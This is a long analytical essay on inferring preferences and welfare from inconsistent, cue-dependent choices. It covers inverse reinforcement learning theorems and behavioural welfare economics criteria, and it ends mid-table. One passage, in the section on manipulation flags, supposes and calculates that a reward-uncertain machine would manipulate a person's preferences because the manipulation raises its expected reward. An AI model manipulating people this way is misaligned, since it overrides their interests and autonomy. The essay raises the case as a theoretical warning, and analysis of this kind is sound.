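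If a cue is exogenous, meaning that it comes and goes regardless of what the agent does, an observer can at best learn how much more the agent gains from one option than from another with the cue and without it. The observer can't learn whether the cue itself makes the agent better or worse off. This limit doesn't apply if the agent can avoid the cue, as the person in Bernheim and Rangel's model does by staying at home.

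An observer who only wants to predict behaviour may not need the exact reward. Rolland and colleagues simulated agents on a windy grid and found that observing agents under four wind distributions gave all the information they could get. The reward remained unidentified, but any reward that fitted the four agents led to the right policy under a new wind distribution. They also simulated a firm's investment decisions, with productivity as the exogenous variable. The equations had rank 552, but identifying the reward required rank 799. Once they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, remaining capital and investment), they could identify it exactly.

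All of these results assume that the agent optimises. Suppose the observer records the cue as part of the state, and the agent picks A without the cue and B with it. The inferred reward function will then favour A without the cue and B with it. The results cannot identify either choice as a mistake, because the assumption of optimality rules mistakes out.

### When the agent may be irrational

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner, which maps reward functions to policies. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. A pair is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π, and the observer must find the right compatible pair. The paper's first theorem is that for every policy π and every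 reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

*Proof.* Let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π.

So behaviour alone does not exclude any reward function. More data cannot help, since the proof already assumes complete knowledge of the policy. Nor can more environments, which were so useful with a rational agent, because there is also a planner that returns the observed policy for each environment. Armstrong and Mindermann express the same point in terms of probability. The probability of a policy given a reward is an average over planners,

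P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) P(p)

and the observer can't calculate it without first deciding how probable each planner is.

Armstrong and Mindermann then consider how badly a machine could do if it tried to help someone without knowing the person's reward. The regret of a policy π under R is the difference between the best achievable value and the value that π achieves. They use a result that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for corrupted reward signals, according to which every policy π satisfies

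max_R Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max_{π′, R} Reg(π′, R).

Whatever the machine does, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible regret. This follows from comparing a reward with its negative. Suppose R is the reward with the widest gap between the best policy and the worst, and their values are 10 and 0. If the machine's policy has a value of 3, its regret under R is 7. Under −R the best possible value is 0 and the machine gets −3, so its regret is 3. The two regrets always add up to 10, so the larger one is at least 5.

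The bound is for the worst case. A machine's expected performance could be much better if it had good grounds for assigning −R a low probability, but those grounds have to come from something other than the behaviour.

### Why a preference for simplicity is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that preferring simpler theories does not rule out the planner in the proof, even though that planner seems contrived because it ignores the reward function completely. Scientists usually rely on this preference to choose between sensible and contrived theories that fit the same data.

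They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. Any compatible pair yields the policy when one applies the planner to the reward, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. But a few extra lines of code are enough to turn the policy into any of these degenerate pairs:

- a planner that always returns the policy, with a reward of zero for everything;
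- a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent actually does and 0 for everything else;
- an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of the reward just described.

These are therefore among the simplest compatible pairs. The zero-reward pair describes an agent that wants nothing, the greedy pair describes one that always succeeds, and the anti-greedy pair describes one that always fails.

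Simplicity also does not distinguish a sensible pair from its opposite. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). If (p, R) fits π, then (−p, −R) does too, because −p(−R) = p(R) = π. Adding a couple of minus signs turns a program for one pair into a program for the other. An observer who weights the pairs by simplicity must therefore give about the same weight to a reasonable account of what someone wants and to the claim that the person wants the reverse and is consistently bad at getting it.

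Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the account we would endorse is more complex than the degenerate ones, though their support for this is mostly qualitative. A reasonable account has to specify how large each bias is in each situation. In one experiment they discuss, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy includes what these people would pay, but not how much of the price was a mistake. A reasonable pair needs that extra information, which makes it longer. The conjecture seems plausible to me only in outline, since nobody has written down a reasonable pair and measured its length, but the result about negated rewards does not depend on it.

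Other measures of simplicity do not work much better. Counting running time as well as length makes little difference, because a planner that returns the policy takes about as long to run as the policy itself. Limiting only the reward's complexity allows the zero reward, and limiting only the planner's complexity allows the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that one could then use one degenerate pair in some states and another in the rest, dividing the complexity between planner and reward in any proportion.

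### One cue-dependent policy and its decompositions

An agent might always pick A without the cue and B with it. Its strict preferences between A and B in the two conditions could take four forms, and for each one, some planner produces this behaviour.

| Reward | Planner | What an assistant should supply |
|---|---|---|
| A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, always | Picks the better option without the cue and the worse one with it | A always |
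| A is worth 1 and B 0 without the cue; A is worth 0 and B 1 with it | Always picks the better option | A without the cue, B with it |
| A is worth 0 and B is worth 1, always | Picks the worse option without the cue and the better one with it | B always |
| A is worth 0 and B 1 without the cue; A is worth 1 and B 0 with it | Always picks the worse option | B without the cue, A with it |

The account in which the agent always favours A and the cue causes errors is close to Bernheim and Rangel's. Their hot mode leads to B whatever the rewards are, but with these rewards the result is the same. The account in which the reward depends on the cue is close to Laibson's. Few people would defend the idea that the agent always picks the worse option, though it fits the behaviour exactly as well as the others.

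The account that the agent always favours B, and errs when the cue is absent, sounds odd when B is a drug. It is more plausible for someone who plans to work every evening and goes out to dinner only when a friend turns up at the door. He may enjoy the dinners more than the work but underrate them when he is alone. People who think we over-intellectualise rewards when they are not at hand have such cases in mind.

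An observer cannot use simplicity to choose between "the cue causes errors" and "the cue's absence causes errors", because each is the negation of the other in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. A third account, in which the reward depends on the cue, isn't clearly simpler or more complex. All three need one conditional clause that refers to the cue, which the first two put in the planner and the third puts in the reward.

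Observing that a person pays to avoid the cue does not identify their reward function either. If we negate both the planner and the reward over the person's whole life, including the payments, the new pair predicts the same payments, but they now count as further mistakes. To reject that pair, we have to assume that people who calmly plan ahead are usually acting in their own interests.

Armstrong and Mindermann work through a similar case in an appendix. They add to each state a flag that never changes and affects only the person's policy. It represents manipulation, from misleading advertisements to brain surgery. With the flag off, the person follows his usual policy, and with it on, he maximises some other reward. Among the pairs they consider, they find three that are compatible. In the first, the person is rational and his reward has changed. In the second, he is no longer rational,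 but by coincidence he still does what his changed reward requires. In the third, his reward is unchanged and something has overridden it. They say that an action "overrides" someone's reward when it puts him in a situation where his behaviour leads to high regret by that reward, so an observer can apply the definition only after choosing a pair.

Uncertainty between the pairs is dangerous if a machine can turn the flag on. Suppose that a machine gives a 95% probability to an unchanging reward and 5% to one that changes with the flag. If it leaves the person alone, he achieves a value of 10 under either reward. The machine could instead make him pursue something very easy, which would be worth 100 if his reward really changes, and whose pursuit would be worth 6 by his unchanging reward. The expected value is then

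0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 6 = 10.7,

which is slightly more than 10. A machine that maximises expected reward would therefore manipulate him, though it thinks this is probably against his interests. The same calculation applies to cues. A machine that gives some credence to cue-dependent rewards may find it easier to trigger a cue and satisfy the resulting want than to help with what the person wanted before.

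### When the model leaves out the cue

In practice, an observer picks a behavioural model, such as the logit formula, and hopes it is close enough. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. They study three standard models: an optimal agent, a Boltzmann-rational agent, and an agent that maximises reward plus a bonus for unpredictability. For each, they derive necessary and sufficient conditions on how far the agent's real policy can depart from the model before the inference goes wrong. They judge the inferred reward by its distance from the true reward and by whether the two are equivalent.

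They stress that someone who uses IRL to copy a demonstrator can tolerate a false reward if it helps with the copying, while someone who wants to know the demonstrator's intentions cannot. In earlier work that they review, Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that a wrong behavioural model can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, which shrink as the model improves. Freedman and colleagues showed in 2020 that being wrong about which options the demonstrator had can be catastrophic in some cases.

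As the pooled estimates for the person in hot mode showed, omitting a cue can reverse the inferred ranking if the cue is common enough. With several recorded states, the observer can also attribute the cue's effect to one of those states. Suppose an agent always values A more but picks B whenever a cue is present. The cue is present 80% of the time in a bar and 10% of the time at home. An observer who records the place but not the cue sees the agent choose A 20% of the time in the bar and 90% at home. Under the logit formula, these shares imply value gaps (A minus B) of −1.39 in the bar and 2.20 at home. The observer concludes that the agent prefers B in bars and wrongly predicts that it would choose B in a bar without the cue.

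The model's fit to the choice frequencies would not reveal the error. Cao and colleagues prove that any policy that gives every action a positive probability can be reproduced by some reward, so a model without the cue can match those frequencies in every recorded state. The omission could still show up in other patterns, such as long runs of B if the cue tends to persist from one choice to the next.

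We can call the inferred reward wrong only if we also have a true reward to compare it with. If the cue causes errors, the observer is wrong to think that the agent sometimes prefers B. If the reward depends on the cue, the agent does sometimes prefer B, and the observer is wrong to attribute this to the bar. We can use Skalse and Abate's conditions to check whether a departure from the model matters for a given true reward, but not to decide which of these accounts gives the true reward.

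### Does simplicity depend on the language?

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their result fails in some languages. One could design a language in which the right planner and reward together have the code "0" and every other pair needs a very long program. Switching languages changes complexities by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large.

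They reply by restricting the result to "reasonable" languages, in which short programs can perform basic operations such as applying a planner to a reward, searching for the highest-valued action, and reversing a sign. Ordinary programming languages qualify. Anyone who designed a language that made the right pair short and those operations long would have built the answer into it, and so would already have made the normative assumption.

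This reply works well against specially designed languages but is less helpful for very small examples. Each program in the table of decompositions is so short that the choice of language could easily matter more than any difference between the accounts. That is a reason not to put much weight on simplicity here, whichever account it appears to favour.

### Do people not agree about each other's mistakes?

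People judge each other's preferences and errors all the time, and their judgements are often similar. If someone heading for the station runs in the wrong direction, hardly anyone concludes that he wants to miss his train. People may therefore seem to have already done what is impossible according to the theorem.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to people too. Since people can't judge each other's objectives from behaviour alone, they must share assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational. Armstrong and Mindermann are optimistic for this reason, because a machine might need only a few such assumptions and could infer the rest from data. Some existing methods start from an assumed bias or learn one from examples.

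The agreement has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. They also cite Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky's study of the Allais paradox, a pair of gambles in which many people's choices violate standard decision theory. The participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Most people would probably agree that a heroin addict who relapses is making a mistake, but they might well disagree about a smoker who has one cigarette at a party. Nobody has much experience judging which of a language model's choices are mistakes.

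A machine could collect these judgements and learn to predict what people call a mistake. That would give it useful information beyond the policy it was trying to decompose, but it would still have to assume that the judgements are correct.

### Can one not look inside an AI system?

The theorem concerns what an observer can infer from a policy. An AI system's developers can also examine its weights and training history. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that looking inside an agent can help, and they illustrate this with a game of poker.

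Alice has a full house, which only an unlikely four of a kind could beat. Her opponent, Bob, has been playing with great confidence. She calls, so the better cards will win. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. The two rewards are exact opposites in this situation, but they lead to the same action. If we could read Alice's algorithm, we could see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she calls when her chances are high or low.

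Armstrong and Mindermann note that this only works if the parts of the algorithm mean what they seem to mean. A variable named "probability of winning" might track something else. The parts of a trained neural network have no names, so researchers must find out by experiment what each one does.

The training history has a similar limitation. If the cue never appeared in training, a system that always picks A would have earned the same reward as one that switches to B under the cue. Even developers who know exactly which outputs they rewarded therefore cannot tell from the training record which of the two they have produced, let alone what its objective is.

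Inspecting a model's internals adds evidence that the theorem leaves out and can make some decompositions much more credible than others. Suppose researchers find that a model computes a score for each option, that the score favours A with or without the cue, and that the cue activates a separate component that forces the choice of B. The choice of B would then look very much like an error caused by the cue. If the cue changed the score itself, it would be more natural to describe the cue as changing the reward. Even in the first case, someone could regard the separate component as part of the model's objective and the score as a routine calculation that isn't part of it. Rejecting that description requires a view about which internal processes express an agent's objective and which interfere with it.

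## Which welfare criteria can be built from inconsistent choices

Someone may have to act for a person whose choices conflict, even when nobody can infer the person's objective from those choices. Economists have proposed several criteria for judging what is better for such a person, which differ in how much they assume beyond the choices. The agents in this section are all people, and the observer could be an economist advising a government or a machine that shops for someone.

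Suppose a woman is choosing a snack. When she is calm, she ranks fruit (x) above cake (y) and cake above crisps (z). The smell of a bakery changes her ranking to y, x, z, and an advertisement for crisps changes it to z, x, y. In each condition she takes the available snack she ranks highest. If somebody else has to buy a snack for her, which one should they choose?

### The unambiguous choice relation

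Bernheim and Rangel's criterion uses only choices. In their terms, {fruit, cake} together with the smell of the bakery is one "generalized choice situation". The analyst decides which situations count, and these form the "welfare-relevant domain". The unambiguous choice relation, P*, ranks x above y if the person never chooses y in these situations when x is available.

If the domain contains the calm choices and the bakery choices, P* ranks fruit and cake above crisps, because she never takes crisps when either of the others is there. It leaves fruit and cake unranked, since she sometimes takes one and sometimes the other. If the domain contains the calm choices and those she makes after the advertisement, only fruit over cake survives. If it contains all three conditions, P* ranks nothing. An analyst who discards every choice made under a cue recovers the full calm ranking, including fruit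 over cake. (Discarding the calm choices would restore a cued ranking just as neatly.)

We can derive P* from the rankings here because she faces every set of snacks in every condition and always follows some ranking. Bernheim and Rangel prove that in such cases P* gives the same result as imagining a separate self for each condition and ranking x above y only when all the selves do. But P* doesn't require separate selves, and it also applies to people who follow no ranking.

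P* cannot contain a cycle. Suppose it ranked fruit above cake, cake above crisps, and crisps above fruit, and a person were offered all three. She would not choose cake when fruit was available, crisps when cake was available, or fruit when crisps were available. She would therefore choose nothing, which contradicts the theory's assumption that she chooses something from every set. The same argument rules out longer cycles. A planner using a cyclic criterion would pay for one "improvement" after another and end up back at the start.

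The proof relies on the person's choice from the full set. Suppose an analyst knows only that someone chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a. These choices form a cycle, so the analyst has no best option to recommend. If the person also picks a from {a, b, c}, she has chosen a with c available, so P* no longer ranks c above a and the cycle is broken. P* still ranks a above b and b above c, but it leaves a and c unranked, so it need not be transitive. Ariel Rubinstein and Yuval Salant independently proposed a similar relation that uses only pairwise choices, and it is cyclic on these data. Anyone who collects only pairwise choices, as researchers usually do with language models, has the same problem.

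Bernheim and Rangel also show that P* "never overrules choice", meaning that if a person chose y from a set, P* by definition ranks nothing else in that set above y. No criterion with this property can make more comparisons than P*. If another criterion ranks x above y and P* does not, then she has at some point chosen y when x was available, and the other criterion overrules that choice.

Under P*, an option can also count as best in a set from which the person never chooses it. A shopper might take strawberry jam whenever there is one other flavour, but buy nothing when there are thirty. Under P*, her best option among the thirty could be either nothing, because that is what she chose, or strawberry, because she prefers it to each alternative when the decision is simple.

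### Why choices should count at all

Even consistent choices can be a poor guide to a person's well-being. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim, 2008) describes a man who always splits a prize equally with his partner because he would feel guilty if he kept it. He might be happiest if somebody else imposed an unequal split, but offering him that option would not reveal this, because he would feel guilty about choosing it too. P* ranks the equal split first, even though an imposed unequal split might be better for him.

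Bernheim accepts such cases but still defines welfare as choice. His practical reasons are that no better proxy for well-being is available, that a choice nobody can reverse without misleading, confusing or coercing the person is probably good for her, and that societies that respect choice tend to do better than those that let officials second-guess it. He also argues that people have a right to determine their own lives, whether or not this makes them happier. He admits that the practical case rests largely on introspection, because nobody can measure well-being directly and compare it with choice. The argument from rights doesn't require that comparison, but it supports letting the woman buy her own snack more than it supports any particular way of buying it for her.

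### Grounds for discarding a choice

P* ranks more options as the domain shrinks, so the analyst has an incentive to discard choices. Bernheim and Rangel want objective grounds for doing so. Their main ground is that the person misperceived the set of options and so was in effect choosing from a different set. She may have attended to only some of the options, forgotten a fact that connects an action to its result, forecast the result wrongly, or learned too slowly from experience. They define a choice in such a suspect situation as a mistake if it conflicts with her choices in situations that are not suspect.

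In their illustration, a man chooses x when he hears the alternatives described, and y when part of the description is in writing. Most people would take the choice of x as the guide to his welfare if the room was dark, if an eye doctor certified that he was blind, or if a brain scan showed damage to his visual system. They can make this judgement without deciding whether x is good for him, because it depends only on whether he could read the description. Similarly, American pedestrians in Britain who look left and step in front of a car coming from the right know which way the traffic runs but are not attending to that fact.

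Bernheim would also provisionally accept weaker evidence, such as a person's own statement that she overlooked a fact, or a simple test showing that she did not know it. When reasonable people agree that a situation makes it hard to take in the facts, the analyst can label it suspect and report how the conclusions change if choices made in it are excluded.

Bernheim and Rangel are much less willing to use a person's higher-level choices to settle the matter. Suppose she would choose to make her snack decisions at home, away from the bakery. Adding that choice situation to the domain leaves P* with the same comparisons or fewer. To discard the bakery choices because of it, the analyst must first decide that a choice between situations has more authority than a choice between snacks. Another choice made at a distance cannot settle whether people choose better at a distance. So an addict's payment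 to avoid a cue is good evidence of what he expects to happen, but it is not enough by itself to disqualify what he does under the cue.

Another possible criterion is whatever the person chooses most often. But an analyst can multiply the number of situations by varying them trivially, so the count of how often she makes each choice has no obvious meaning. She might also choose best under a rare condition, for instance if she only understands the options when they are presented in an unusual way.

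Addiction is the main application. Bernheim and Rangel argue that repeated drug use disrupts the brain system that forecasts rewards, so choices made under drug cues are based on badly processed information. They argue that this holds "whether or not that system also plays a role in hedonic experience". This argument requires weaker assumptions than their earlier one, which identified a person's preferences with what he enjoys.

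The case for calling a cue-triggered choice a mistake is still less secure than the case of the dark room. Bernheim separates identifying the options and their consequences from choosing among them, and expects science to find faults more easily in the first task because its questions are mostly mechanical. A blind man's failure to read is a good example of such a fault. Someone with a craving may know every relevant fact but give some of them little weight, and it is hard to say whether he has failed to process information or now wants something different. Neuroscience helps if it shows that the brain's forecast of the reward is wrong. Evidence that the cue makes the reward more attractive does not by itself identify a mistake.

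### Does P* do too little, or let judgement back in?

P* can be very permissive when no choices are discarded. Bernheim and Rangel prove that, in this case, every competitive equilibrium is efficient in a weak sense as long as firms maximise profit, whatever pattern consumers' choices follow. A competitive market in addictive drugs would therefore be efficient in this sense if it had no other defects. They regard the theorem's generality as a strength, but it also means that unrefined P* provides no reason to protect an addict from the market.

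The difficulty is worse for decisions that unfold over time. In a standard model of impatience, a person multiplies the value of everything after today by an extra factor β. Suppose β is 0.95, each period is a day, and there is no other discounting. One plan gives her 4 units of utility thirty days from now, another gives 1 unit on that same day, and neither gives anything on other days. By the formula that Bernheim and Rangel derive, P* would rank the larger plan higher only if it gave more than about 4.4 units. Four units is too few because an analyst can invent a series of decisions in which taking the larger plan today exposes her to a temptation tomorrow, and she picks the smaller plan to avoid it. Since she sometimes chooses the smaller plan, P* cannot rank it lower.

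One proposal is to exclude decisions made in stages and keep those in which a person commits to a whole plan at once. With an ordinary budget, the best plan is then the one she would commit to at the beginning. This result is far more useful, but it depends on judging that staged decisions are not a coherent guide to her welfare.

In simpler cases P* can at least put bounds on welfare. Suppose that cake costs £2 and is worth £3 to the woman when she is calm and £5 when she smells baking. If the shop stops selling cake, more than £3 would compensate her in either condition, and less than £1 would compensate her in neither. P* does not settle whether an amount between £1 and £3 would be enough. If the smell raised the value of cake only to £3.10, this range would be £1 to £1.10. Bernheim and Rangel prove that, in general, P* approaches the ordinary welfare standard as inconsistencies shrink.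 Critics are right that P* gives little guidance when cues have large effects, which is when people most want it.

P* never establishes whether the cue itself makes the person better or worse off. If the prices and snacks stay the same and only the smell goes away, the range of compensation includes zero. This resembles the theorem in inverse reinforcement learning that choices cannot reveal the value of exogenous variables, which the agent cannot change.

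The welfare ranking also depends on what counts as an ancillary condition. Bernheim treats hunger at the time of choosing as ancillary and hunger at the time of eating as part of the option. This works for someone who orders next week's lunches on an empty stomach. But someone with a craving may consume a minute after choosing, with the same craving present both times. If the analyst treats the craving as part of the option, the rankings no longer conflict, and P* matches each in its own circumstances.

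Outside judgement therefore enters through the choice of domain and the description of the options. Bernheim and Rangel reply that their framework at least shows where two analysts disagree, and that every refinement has to respect some of the person's choices and all of her unambiguous ones. This rules out any refinement of the calm and bakery choices that puts crisps first. But whether fruit or cake ranks higher depends entirely on the judgement about the cue.

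### The cold self and the combined self

The 2004 addiction model takes the person's cold-mode ranking as the standard, so for the woman it gives the ranking x, y, z whichever cue she meets. The model is most convincing when a drug leads someone to act against plans he made with full knowledge of the facts. Bernheim now regards it as an application of P* in which the evidence about the brain justifies discarding choices made in the hot mode.

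Applied as a general rule, however, the cold standard condemns some choices that seem good. In Pennesi's example, a photograph of a starving child prompts someone to donate. The donor is in a hotter state than usual, but it would be odd to call the donation a mistake. A defender of the cold standard can answer that it applies only where there is specific evidence of a malfunction, as there is for drugs. But then the reason for rejecting a choice is the malfunction, not the hot state.

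Pennesi's other candidate is the combined utility of the two selves. It ranks the options x, y, z when the woman is calm and matches her cued ranking when she meets a cue, so the hot self's concern for the child counts. By this standard, an advertisement is good for someone if the hot self values the product more than the cold self does, and bad if the hot self values it less.

Choices alone don't provide enough information for that comparison. In the energy-drink example, the new drink is worth 0 to the cold self and 1 to the hot self. If the hot self has a weight of 0.6, the combined value of the new drink is 0.6, compared with 0 without the advertisement. Subtracting 2 from the hot self's values for both drinks lowers the combined value of the new drink to −0.6, which makes the advertisement harmful. Yet the person makes the same choices at every intensity of the cue, because both drinks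 have lost the same amount of value. An analyst who uses this standard to assess advertising therefore has to determine the hot self's level of satisfaction from evidence other than choices.

### Working back from a model of the distortion

Some economists specify how preferences produce choices, then infer the preferences from the choices. Rubinstein and Salant proposed in 2012 that the analyst should state how circumstances can distort a person's ranking, then look for an underlying ranking that could have produced all the observed choices. Suppose that any condition, calm or cued, can swap at most one pair of adjacent options. The calm ranking x, y, z and the bakery ranking y, x, z are one swap apart, so either could be the underlying one. The rankings x, y, z and z, x, y are two swaps apart, and the only ranking within one swap of both is x, z, y, so on this theory the woman's true ranking,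 once the advertisement is included, is one she never displays.

In Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay's 2012 model, a person has a stable ranking but notices only some of the options. The model's one restriction, as described in *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (Akgün and Gerasimou, 2026), is that removing an option she had not noticed does not change which others she notices. This restriction lets us infer a preference in the earlier example of the person who picks a over b, b over c, c over a, and a from all three. Removing b from the full set changes her choice from a to c, so she must have noticed b. Since she chose a when she had noticed b, she prefers a to b.

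Akgün and Gerasimou find 11 combinations of ranking and attention that fit these four choices. All of them rank a above b, but c comes last in six, in the middle in three, and first in two. In those two, she likes c best but overlooks it whenever b is available. P*, however, ranks b above c because she never chooses c when b is available. A model of attention can thus contradict even an unambiguous pattern of choice, which is its main appeal to anyone who thinks people regularly miss good options.

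The snack choices she makes when calm are consistent with one another, and so are those she makes under each cue. A person who noticed only one snack each time could make any of these sets of choices, however she ranked the snacks. With this model, the analyst can therefore infer nothing about her preferences without evidence about what she noticed, such as evidence that the smell of baking made her overlook the fruit.

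Akgün and Gerasimou tested such models on two experiments in which people chose from sets drawn from four or five alternatives. Most participants were perfectly consistent. Models of limited attention explained more of the others than a rival model in which the person first makes a shortlist, but they would also fit random choices more often. Thousands of versions of a model often fitted a single participant's choices in the four-option experiment, and hundreds of thousands in the five-option one. The researchers reduced these numbers by preferring versions closer to full rationality, in which the person notices as much as possible. This makes the models more usable, but someone who overlooks a great deal will look more attentive than she is.

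Bernheim objects to the whole strategy because models with different welfare implications can predict the same choices. Take an impatient person with β of 0.5 and no other discounting. She weights today and the next three days at 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Perhaps her true weights are all 1 and the pull of the present misleads her. Perhaps they are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and anxiety about the distant future misleads her. She might also contain a patient planner and an impulsive doer who bargain each day. No test on her choices can separate these accounts, so passing such tests is no evidence that a model is right about her welfare. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the same problem arises for planners and rewards, and it calls for the same kind of normative assumption here.

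### Counting departures from a ranking

Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester proposed in 2015 to choose the ranking that comes closest to the behaviour. For every choice, their index counts how many available options the candidate ranking places above the chosen one, which is the number of swaps needed to bring the chosen option to the top. The best ranking needs the fewest swaps over all the choices. The method always identifies a best ranking, apart from ties, and the minimum number of swaps also measures how inconsistent the person is.

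Suppose the woman chooses ten times from each of the four sets that contain at least two snacks, six times when calm and four times after the crisps advertisement. The ranking x, y, z needs 16 swaps and z, x, y needs 18. The ranking x, z, y needs only 14, so it is selected, although she doesn't follow it in either state. Another common index, used by Akgün and Gerasimou, counts the choices that must be dropped to make the rest consistent. This index selects x, y, z, which requires dropping 12 choices, against 14 for x, z, y. We can't tell from her behaviour which way of counting is right.

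The result also depends on how often she meets the cue. In the bakery example, the index selects the calm ranking if she smells baking less than half the time and the cued ranking if she smells it more often. Moving to a flat above the bakery could therefore reverse what the index counts as good for her. Bernheim and Rangel's objection to following the majority of choices applies here, since a common condition need not be a good one. A defender can answer that frequent choices deserve weight when nobody knows which conditions are good. That seems reasonable for random slips, which should cancel out, but a cue pushes her choices in the same direction each time.

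### Learning from people whom the cue does not affect

When nearly all of someone's choices are suspect, as with severe dementia, Bernheim and Rangel suggest using the choices of similar people whose decisions are more reliable. Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck developed a method in 2020 that uses other people's choices differently. They assume that anyone who makes the same choice under both frames, or ways of presenting the decision, is revealing a preference.

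Suppose researchers randomly expose half of a large group to the smell of baking. Without the smell, 70% of people choose fruit over cake, and with the smell, 40% do. If the smell never makes anyone switch from cake to fruit, then 40% would choose fruit either way, 30% would choose cake either way, and 30% would switch from fruit to cake. Among the consistent choosers, four in seven (57%) prefer fruit. The share of the whole group that prefers fruit is between 40% and 70%, depending on what the switchers prefer.

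The method does not require anyone to declare the cued or the calm choices mistaken. Its weak point is that it infers the preferences of switchers from those of consistent people, and the two groups' preferences may differ. Someone with a mild preference is easier to sway, and an addict may be both easier to sway and worse off for it. Researchers can adjust for observed differences, such as age or income, and otherwise report the bounds. Consistency also does not prove good judgement, because a person who is always in hot mode chooses the same thing with and without the experimenter's cue. For the woman with the snacks, the method gives at most a probability that she prefers fruit, based on people who resemble her.

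### Measuring well-being directly

When people's choices conflict, one could ask them how they feel, which provides evidence from outside the disputed choices. Jonathan Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan, for instance, found that higher cigarette taxes are associated with greater reported happiness among smokers, as one would expect if smoking is often a mistake.

Bernheim argues that reports of happiness are at least as hard to interpret as choices. What someone reports depends on how she feels, which aspects of her life she thinks the question covers, and the scale she has made up for answering it. Suppose people use the midpoint of a seven-point scale for whatever is typical in their lives. If economic growth raises everyone's well-being from 5 to 8 in some underlying unit, the average answer stays at 4, and researchers could wrongly conclude that growth does not make people happier. He shows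 that if people use the scale in other plausible ways, reported happiness could even rise when well-being falls. He therefore does not accept the tobacco result as evidence that the tax benefits smokers.

Brain measurements do not remove the problem, because researchers identify a region with pleasure by correlating its activity with what people report or choose. Any uncertainty about those reports and choices therefore affects the brain measure. Bernheim also doubts that sensations are all that matters. Many people would choose a two-week holiday over a pill that gave them the exact experience and memory of one.

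Advocates of measurement can point out that nobody has checked choice against well-being either. Bernheim concedes that it may be impossible to settle which proxy is better. To assess the effect of a cue, reports would be most useful if people gave them after consuming each option both with and without the cue. An analyst who finds that cake is more enjoyable near the bakery would still have to decide how much enjoyment matters.

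### Is there an inner rational agent?

Many of these criteria try to recover what the woman would choose if nothing interfered with her judgement. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that there may be no such choice to recover. They describe the usual approach as treating departures from rational choice theory as mistakes and reconstructing the preferences people would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly. This, they say, implicitly divides a human being into an inner rational agent and an outer psychological shell that traps it.

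Good reasoning does not obviously produce stable preferences. Even with complete information, unlimited attention and faultless logic, the woman may still want cake when she smells baking and fruit when she doesn't. Saying that she "really" prefers fruit assumes that she has an underlying ranking that smells cannot affect, and psychology gives little reason to expect one. Thoma (2020), who discusses Sugden's later book on the subject, considers this a powerful critique of what recent proposals have in common.

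It damages some of the criteria more than others. Using unrefined P* requires no claim about hidden preferences, and Bernheim says it works even if true preferences do not exist. He notes that someone who chooses by running down a checklist can be consistent without pursuing any objective. The refinement is more vulnerable. A brain scan might show that the woman processed information badly near the bakery. That is a reason to ignore her choice of cake, but to replace it with fruit, the analyst has to assume that she would have chosen as she does when calm if she had processed the information well.

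One defence of purification is that it does not need an inner agent. *The econ within or the econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. On the structural account, one can criticise a smoker who wants above all to stay healthy, believes that smoking will harm him, and prefers to smoke whenever he sees a pack. His attitudes clash even if no inner agent has reached a different conclusion. His purified preference is the one he would have without the clash. This answers the psychological complaint well, but it does not always produce a single ranking. The smoker's attitudes mostly favour not smoking, but the woman could become coherent by always preferring fruit or by always preferring cake, and coherence alone does not favour either.

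Some of the disagreement was over whom the critique covers. The philosopher Daniel Hausman commented on the paper, and in their reply, *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledged that Hausman did not fully endorse the approach they were attacking.

Under Sugden's alternative, the opportunity criterion he set out in 2004, a person is better placed when she can choose from a larger set, whatever she turns out to want. This avoids having to decide which of her preferences are authentic. One set offers more opportunity than another if it contains everything in the other and something else. Collins, in *Robert Sugden’s The Community of Advantage*, describes Sugden's larger aim as replacing utilitarianism with contractarianism as the moral basis of economics. The economist then addresses people who are looking for terms they can all accept, rather than advising a benevolent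 planner on how to satisfy them.

Cues pose no problem for this criterion because it doesn't depend on her choices. For the same reason, it doesn't help someone who has to buy the snack. The most serious objection is that some people want fewer options. An addict who pays to check into a locked clinic has less opportunity once he is inside. Sugden answers that a person can take responsibility for whatever she chooses at any time and regard her later changes of mind as her own. Many people think of themselves this way when they order dessert after planning not to. It is harder to expect this of an addict who has asked someone to lock the door, though one could add that the clinic's existence gives him an option he would otherwise lack.

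The table shows the results of applying each criterion to the woman's calm ranking x, y, z together with one cue at a time. The results for minimal swaps assume that she faces each set of snacks equally often.

| Criterion | Data needed | Bakery: cued ranking y, x, z | Advertisement: cued ranking z, x, y |
|---|---|---|---|
| P*, keeping all choices | Choices from sets of every size, with and without the cue | x and y above z; x and y unranked | x above y; nothing else ranked |
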